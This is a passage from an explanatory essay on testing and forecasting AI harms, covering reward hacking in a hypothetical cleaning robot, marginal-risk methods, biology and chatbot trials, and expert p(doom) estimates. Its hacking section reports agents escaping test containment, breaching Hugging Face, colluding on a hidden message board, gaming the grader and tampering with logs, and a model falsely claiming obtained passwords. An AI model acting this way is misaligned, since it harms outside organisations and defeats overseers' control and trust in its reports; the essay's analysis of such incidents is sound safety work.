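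How governments and employers should respond to the decline depends on its cause. Lambert and Schindler consider their result good news because managers can learn to train juniors remotely, whereas a decline caused by AI might call for more drastic policies. Firms that bring everyone back to the office could provide a test. If remote work caused the decline, these firms should start hiring juniors again, even if they use AI heavily.

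## Controlled tests of what AI does and could do

In a controlled test, researchers change one thing on purpose and compare the result with what happens when they leave it alone. Outside a test, several things often change at once. For example, a firm that calls its staff back to the office usually makes other changes too, so if it then hires more juniors, there could be several reasons. Researchers can also test for a harm before anybody has suffered it, which a court or an incident database can't do. But tests take place in artificial settings, and somebody still has to argue that the outside world is similar enough for the results to apply.

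### The cleaning robot

In the mid-2010s, public discussion of AI accidents was often about superintelligent machines pursuing the wrong goal. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued that such scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". The group, whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, described five problems that researchers could study in the systems of the day. They illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

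- side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster;
- reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision;
- scalable oversight: it can't ask people about every object, so it may throw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers;
- unsafe exploration: it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket;
- distributional shift: it takes habits that were safe in an office to a factory floor.

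A researcher can build any of these problems into a simulated office and count how often the robot fails, for example by breaking a vase. Even someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy can run this test.

Designing the test is difficult because the researcher has to choose a baseline to compare the outcome with. Penalising the robot for every change to the room since the start would give it a reason to stop people moving their own chairs. A better baseline is how the room would look if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The same problem of choosing a baseline arose with the self-driving car that steered into the safety fence.

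A robot that breaks simulated vases shows that a certain kind of mistake happens, but not that a far more capable system would make the same mistake with far worse results. Amodei and colleagues predicted that these problems would matter more as AI systems took on more important work.

### What a model adds

A chatbot that gives dangerous information adds little danger if a search engine gives the same information just as quickly. To estimate this added danger, or marginal risk, a tester therefore has to know what people could already do without the chatbot. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download.

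1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the risk exists without the model.
3. Establish which defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because hackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them, but the new models let someone with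 no skill use a laptop or phone to make them of a particular person.

A test's result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose each new model makes some attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Each release seems almost harmless compared with its predecessor, but after ten releases the attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed. A developer who compares each model only with the latest rival would miss this cumulative increase. Comparing with a world without AI would capture it, but would also count what older models already made possible as the newest model's effect.

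Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't weigh a model's benefits or deal with dangers nobody has thought of. In a footnote they also set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios". That exclusion is understandable in a paper about misuse, but the focus on marginal risk doesn't justify it. Any risk of AI takeover would be entirely marginal, since AI can't take over in a world without AI.

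*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

### Novices in a laboratory

One of the few tests that make the comparison is in biology. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, which has led to fears that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, examined whether the models help amateurs do laboratory work.

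The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. They worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that stand in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless type of virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

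Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Hong and colleagues calculate that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 2.62. At the rate seen in the trial, about 66 of 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone. With AI, the number could be anywhere from 16 to 172.

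The trial therefore can't rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they consulted expected 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. It found no significant difference, but this doesn't show that AI doesn't help.

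Results for the smaller steps suggest that AI helped somewhat. Growing cells was the easiest of the three tasks, and 53 people managed it with AI, compared with 42 without. Those with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. Even so, modest help seems more likely than none. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

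The work was easier than it would be for a real attacker because the trial provided a laboratory and materials. But it was harder in that participants couldn't study at home and had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker could take a year. Participants were also beginners, so the trial can't show what the same models would do for a trained biologist. More capable models have since replaced the ones in the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

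### Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

Other trials examine whether AI harms the people who use it. Like research on teenagers and phones, they have to deal with possible reverse causation, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports one of the first large trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. After adjustment for time spent, people who spoke to the chatbot ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent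 than those who chose their own topics.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. This is the easiest finding to misreport. The study was a randomised trial, but participants chose how long to talk, so this result is only a correlation.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly among participants overall, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain that. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell over a week among people who talked daily to a companion chatbot, but it also fell in the control group, possibly because daily questions from researchers made people feel that somebody cared. The better evidence for a benefit is that on most days the chatbot users felt less lonely than the controls straight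 after a session. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting a randomly assigned stranger every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), altered a model's internal calculations to give it five personalities, from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but the gap had shrunk to four points by the twentieth session. Even so, people who talked to the warm versions were sadder when conversations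 ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future.

The warm versions made no measurable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of ±0.05). This null result is much more informative than the one in the biology trial, because the margin is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for a minority who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. The signal is based on a month of survey answers and isn't a diagnosis, and nobody yet knows how many of these people would develop a serious problem.

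The newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 46th. That group also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. The two-week group's mood and general wellbeing didn't measurably change.

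Uneven drop-out weakens this result. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, but only 74% of the one-day group did, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. If the people who left the one-day group had busy social lives, those who remained would look lonelier, which would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they corrected for drop-out, though they could correct only for characteristics they had measured. Participants also knew what they had given up, so they may have deliberately spent time with friends.

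The British and American results are compatible because the trials tested different things. One compared a warm chatbot with a cold one, and the other compared having AI with not having it. If the harm comes from people no longer asking colleagues for help, a cold chatbot could cause it as easily as a warm one.

The participants in these trials were adults, so the results reveal little about the suicidal teenagers in the chatbot lawsuits. No ethics board would let researchers test a chatbot on a suicidal child. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that studies have documented dependency-like use in some groups but haven't measured its effect on whole populations.

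### How AI hacking became a documented harm

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Harm from AI hackers was still largely projected from what models could do in tests.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI said that models were completing apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model that could complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. But these exercises usually have a known solution and no defenders trying to remove the intruder, so success shows that a model has a skill but doesn't show that it could carry out a real attack on a target such as a bank.

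In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 real organisations and had got into a few of them. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, though Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish the technical traces that would have let outsiders check its account. It had no obvious reason to invent a story in which spies misused its own product, but it sells AI for defence and so gains if customers fear AI attacks. The marginal risk is also unclear, because state-backed hackers could have attacked the same organisations without Claude, though probably more slowly or with more staff.

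The break-ins of 2026 were different because no human attacker chose the victims. The best documented began as a test of hacking skill inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents (copies of a model that act on their own) were looking for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face still had to find out what the intruder had done in its systems.

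Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost control of some of its tests. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Outsiders have checked the Hugging Face case far more thoroughly than the espionage case. OpenAI (2026) had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of what the models had done, and asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working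 separately had shared an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs as part of that effort.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that hacks its reward by blinding itself so that it sees no mess. In this incident ten years later, agents did something similar on a much larger scale. They tried to deceive the program that graded their work, and broke into another company in the process. Reward hacking, one of the worries from 2016, is therefore now a documented harm with a named victim.

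### Dangerous systems or careless tests?

On one view, these break-ins show little more than bad security at the laboratories. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged by May, more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured.

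The other view is that a properly designed system would not have exploited the security weakness. OpenAI described the actions as misaligned, meaning they departed from the goals of the task, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios reports that researchers warn better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

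Both sides have identified a real cause. Better isolation would have contained the agents, and the chatbots of 2023 lacked the skill to escape even the same badly secured environment. Angela Lipps's arrest was likewise the fault of both the Fargo police and their face-recognition software. The two sides mainly disagree about what will happen next. A company can fix the security flaws it knows about, but these agents were good at finding flaws that nobody had noticed, so carelessness will explain less of each future escape if models keep improving. That seems a good reason to take the second view seriously. The first view is right that the incident is weak evidence about ordinary customers' use of AI, because customers don't get a model with reduced safeguards and instructions to practise hacking.

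Researchers could settle part of the dispute by putting the same models back into a sealed copy of the test and changing one condition at a time to see what stops the attack. For example, they could restore the safeguards, explicitly forbid outside access, or use a scoring system the agents can't fool. METR says a thorough independent inquiry would need access to run such experiments, along with complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

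Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigators' review to the events of 7 to 13 July, so they couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in May. Repeating the test in the sealed copy might also mislead. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Good behaviour in the sealed copy would therefore be weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

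### From capability to harm

Even a reliable test of what a model can do leaves out most of what determines how much harm follows. For deliberate misuse, the missing quantities can be written as a comparison:

added harm = (attempts with AI × chance of success with AI − attempts without AI × chance of success without AI) × damage per success

Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success. If AI raises that chance to 1.4%, the expected number of successes rises from 0.10 a year to 0.14. If AI also encourages ten more groups to try, the expected number rises to 0.28. The biology trial could measure only AI's effect on the chance of success, because the researchers decided how many people would try.

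The number of attempts depends on access and intent. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer if it notices abuse, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Many people want to steal money and very few want to start an epidemic, which is one reason fraud is the more common use of AI. A lack of harmful intent is less of a safeguard when an AI agent chooses the target, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI wanted.

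An attack's chance of success depends on the target's defences as well as the attacker's skill. A spam filter can block a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. A model that finds software flaws can help a company fix them, if the company looks for them before attackers do. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while the company has to find them all. A hacking test without defenders can't show which side gains more from a better model, and the answer may differ between a bank with a large security team and a village clinic.

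Copying software is much cheaper than training people, so scale affects both the number of attempts and the damage. A defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 will probably hold against ten intruders, but it would let about 12 out of 1,200 through, unless the software copies are so alike that whatever stops one stops them all.

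## Forecasts of harm and how earlier ones turned out

Tests of a model's abilities don't measure how many attackers will use it or how well their targets will defend themselves, and nobody has good data on either for the largest harms. Researchers therefore ask experts to estimate the overall risk as a probability.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists about 24 risks from AI over the five years to September 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

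To qualify, participants needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. The researchers invited 826 people from their own list and participants' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants came through a public form and professional networks. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to complete a long survey about its dangers, which could raise the survey's averages considerably. If the invitees who completed the survey put a risk at 20% on average, and the four-fifths who didn't would have said 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 8%.

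For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is much lower than the one for deaths, so a "21% chance of catastrophe" is much less alarming than a 21% chance of a million deaths. American regulators value preventing one death at over $10 million, which would make a million deaths more than 100 times as bad as a $100 billion loss. At the rate reported to the FBI in 2025, losses from all online crime would pass $100 billion in five years.

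The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes (95% interval) | With "pragmatic mitigations" |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
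| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might have moved with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the average might be from the truth or how much the experts disagreed. An average of 21.5% could mean that every expert said about 21.5%, or that a quarter said 80% and the rest said 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

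The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Many of the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps somebody build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 such risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, but the experts did not claim this.

In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimates fell for all 24 risks, and fell most for those that had started high. For example, the estimated chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals against human ones fell from about 17% to 9%. But five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

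This drop is weak evidence that safeguards would work. The researchers described the scenario in one sentence, so one expert may have pictured an international treaty and another a few company policies. People who answer the same question with and without safeguards also tend to give a lower number when safeguards are included. The researchers didn't ask which safeguards would help or what they would cost.

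### A probability without a base rate

Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, and they cite ones from American dam safety. Engineers assessing a dam can get a base rate from the share of other dams that have failed. There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that gathering this evidence by experiment would be reckless unless we were already confident that AI can't cause extinction.

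Estimates of p(doom), the field's term for the probability that AI destroys humanity, are subjective probabilities. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, they express how strongly someone believes something on the available evidence, although television viewers may take them for measurements. A person who says 20% considers the event about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. We can't check a single estimate of this kind, but if a forecaster makes hundreds of them, we can check whether about 20% of the events she puts at 20% happen.

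A subjective probability also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) compares a fair coin with a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. The chance of heads is 50% for both, although we know much more about the first. The post argues that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a probability can ask the person who gave it.

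Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks analysts should ask this every time. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. If the hidden sides have the same proportion of stars, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But from the visible sides we know only that the chance is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls the "belief", and at most 4/6, which he calls the "plausibility". The difference between these two numbers measures our ignorance.

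Lohn applies this to an estimate of 25% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. One expert might have strong evidence, with 25% pointing to extinction and 75% against. Another might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against, and ignorance making up the remaining 99.6%. Both could report 25%, because a quarter of the evidence each has points to extinction. A government should respond to them differently, because research could change the second expert's mind much more easily than the first's.

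Published estimates also measure different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a single probability is informative only if its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%, while warning readers to hold such numbers "very lightly". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. It also gives the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate as a probability of extinction, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse that leaves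 survivors.

A forecast's conclusion can depend entirely on which outcome it considers. A 2025 RAND study concluded that nuclear war could not cause extinction, because there are too few warheads. An article in Breakthrough Journal argues that extinction is therefore the wrong standard for AI safety, since such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. This seems right for most policy, because a government would want to prevent either outcome.

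### Are the numbers only guesses?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against using these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases or with a reliable theory. Astronomers have both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither, so Narayanan and Kapoor call their estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

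The spread of estimates supports this criticism. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them said 12% or more. The superforecasters, people with excellent records on political and economic questions, had a median of 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

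A forecaster's good record on other questions wouldn't show that their estimates of tiny risks can be trusted, because scoring rules barely penalise people who exaggerate such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but the event would almost never happen and her score would hardly suffer. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting that she overestimates tiny risks. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong even once, so cautious forecasters have a reason to round up.

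Their argument is also about political legitimacy. A government that restricts open AI models has to explain the restriction to the people it disadvantages, and "several experts said 10%" is a weak explanation. Big Technology similarly complained in 2026 that adding a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. Some safety researchers also dislike giving such percentages. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes one of them, Neel Nanda, who declines to give a figure because he isn't confident in it and thinks that asking for one implies it matters more than it does.

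Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a forecast without a number is still a guess. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, said in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* (Broad and Metz, 2026) that it was "no contest": he would worry more about a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions than about an AI. He gave no percentages, but he was plainly judging relative probability. Percentages would have shown whether he thought the virus was twice as likely or 1,000 times as likely.

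Policies contain such judgements as well. Suppose that a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. On average it pays for itself if the disaster's probability is above 2%:

break-even probability = $10 billion ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 2%

A minister who accepts these costs and rejects the safeguard as "too speculative" is acting as if the probability were below 2%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI policymakers to NASA before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to cite, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch or wait for better probabilities.

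Nobody can avoid the judgement, as the defenders say, but the critics are right that a number can make it look better founded than it is. The minister in the example only needs to know whether the probability is above 2%. If sensible people's estimates run from 0.4% to 12%, they don't settle that, and quoting the average would hide this. The estimates are more useful for finding out why people disagree. Someone who says 0.4% and someone who says 12% can each name an event that would change their mind, and both can then watch for those events.

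### Four warnings

Past warnings can show how people go wrong when they predict harm from a new technology, but they don't provide a base rate for extinction.

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy would need half of the grid within ten years. They wanted more coal-fired power, and Mills had written the underlying report for a group funded by the coal industry. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found within months that the 8% figure was about eight times too high, partly because Mills had assumed that an ordinary computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. This was an error about current use, and anyone could have checked the assumption by measuring a computer's power use. Data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2010 and, even after years of growth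 in AI, 4.7% in 2024.

In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser warned of a "filter bubble", in which personalised search results and feeds would enclose people in information that confirmed their views. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had described a similar danger ten years earlier. Academics working with Meta found that during the 2020 US election, about half of what the median American Facebook user saw came from like-minded sources. For about a fifth of users, the share was more than three-quarters. In an experiment with 23,000 users, the researchers also cut such content by about a third for three months for a randomly chosen group. The change had no measurable effect on that group's political attitudes.

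Pariser was therefore right that many people see mostly agreeable material, but the evidence doesn't support his claim about its effect. Three months may be too short to undo a decade of influence, and the experiments in which people gave up Instagram have the same limitation. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that early writers assumed technology would trap people in bubbles simply because it could. He sees the same mistake in predictions that language models by themselves would destroy democratic institutions.

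In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Many researchers mocked this caution as publicity. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

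OpenAI's caution probably doesn't explain why so little happened. Two graduates of Brown University built and released a copy of the full model in August 2019, and no wave of abuse followed. But language models later became useful to fraudsters, and the FBI now counts thousands of complaints that mention AI. OpenAI correctly identified the kind of harm, but it came years later and from much better models. Both the company's admirers and its critics can claim to have been right, because it hadn't said when the harm would come or how much to expect.

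Deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, led to more specific predictions. In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That December, Meta reported that AI-made content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from the same year and found that half weren't meant to deceive. Some candidates, for example, used AI to translate their own speeches.

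Meta had an interest in a low figure, and the fact-checkers couldn't see private messages. The figure also measures how common the fakes were, not whether they influenced voters. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote. Biden won easily. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with 63% of the vote. Nobody has shown that either fake changed the result, although some people may not have voted because of one.

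Meanwhile, deepfakes were harming people who were mentioned less often in these warnings. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic, nearly all of them showing women who hadn't consented. While politicians worried about forged speeches, people were already using the technology against actresses, and later used it against schoolgirls. Warnings about AI hacking, by contrast, came true in the break-ins of 2025 and 2026.

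### Reassurances that failed

People who say that a technology will do no harm are also making a forecast. In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in *Newsweek* that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper". Employment in American newspaper newsrooms fell by 57% between 2008 and 2020, according to the Pew Research Center. The financial crisis caused some of that fall, but much of the advertising that had paid for the journalists had moved online. Stoll was right that the early internet was slow and chaotic, but he assumed that it would stay that way.

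Experts have made the same mistake about AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to solve about 13% by June 2022 and about half by 2025. A Google model solved half in June 2022. Forecasts of slow progress suggest that governments have time to prepare, but in this case progress expected to take four years took about one.

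These cases can't show whether warnings or reassurances are usually right, because they are a selected sample. Writers repeat the 1999 electricity forecast and quote Stoll because both were so wrong. Few people remember a warning of moderate harm that was moderately accurate. If 100 out of 1,000 warnings came true, an author could fill a book with either the failures or the successes.

A fairer test scores every forecast in a set fixed in advance. The 2022 tournament allows this because its participants also answered questions about the next few years. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored those answers in 2025, it found that the superforecasters and the AI experts had both underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and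 Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

Superforecasters were more mistaken than the experts about the olympiad and also less worried about extinction. Their mistake is a reason to trust their 0.38% somewhat less, because a low estimate may rest partly on the expectation that powerful AI is far away. But it doesn't justify adopting the experts' 3%, since misjudging the speed of progress doesn't show that someone is wrong about what powerful AI would do. A forecaster could accept that AI will soon surpass every mathematician and still think that people will keep control of it.

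### When a warning prevents the harm

Most warnings are about harm that will follow unless people act. If people act and the harm doesn't follow, the outcome alone doesn't show whether they prevented it or the warning was wrong. This prevention problem makes good warnings look foolish. It also gives bad forecasters an excuse, because they can claim their warnings averted the disaster. Huber and Mills can't use that excuse, because nobody limited internet use to save electricity.

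When a predicted harm doesn't occur, evidence can sometimes show whether repairs prevented it or the warning was wrong. If the warning was right, the fault should have existed before people repaired it, harm should have occurred where repairs failed, and those who ignored the warning should have fared worse.

The year-2000 computer bug can be checked in all of these ways. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so some programs would read 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, described the danger in a 1993 *Computerworld* article titled "Doomsday 2000". Estimates of subsequent worldwide spending on repairs ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. On 1 January 2000 the power stayed on and aircraft kept flying, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

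The Y2K bug was real. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed whenever a customer used a credit card that expired in 2000. Some faults remained after the repairs. For several months in 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but they had few serious failures. This suggests that the predictions of general collapse were exaggerated and that some of the money was wasted. However, these countries relied less on computers and could use software that American manufacturers had already corrected. The fault was real, though the warning probably overstated the scale of the disaster, and nobody can say how much of the spending was necessary.

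Lazar makes a similar claim about biased algorithms in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay. He thinks these algorithms have done less damage than a reader of the early research might have feared because the warnings worked, not because they were overblown. He says researchers exposed the bias, proposed ways to reduce it and argued against deploying systems that nobody could fix.

One pair of studies comes close to measuring what would have happened without the research, which Lazar doesn't do. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. It was wrong up to 35% of the time for darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test later that year, all three companies had cut this error rate, by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't tested, had error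 rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The difference suggests that the criticism worked, although the companies named in the first study may have tuned their software to the published test, and nobody had measured the other two beforehand.

That result covers one function of a few products. Bias has persisted elsewhere, for example in the face-recognition software that British police were using in 2025. Some of the most famous research also came too late to count as a warning. Hospitals were already using the algorithm that underrated black patients' needs when researchers found the fault, so their work could only stop existing harm.

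Lazar's premise that the total harm has been modest is a harder problem. Algorithmic discrimination often goes unrecorded, so a low count could mean that the research prevented discrimination or that nobody noticed it. Auditors could find out more by comparing employers that changed their hiring software after the early studies with employers that didn't.

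## Does talk of future catastrophe distract from present harm?

Research on biased algorithms can reduce harm only if people pay attention to it. Critics such as Timnit Gebru, who helped expose the errors in face analysis, say that warnings of human extinction draw that attention away.

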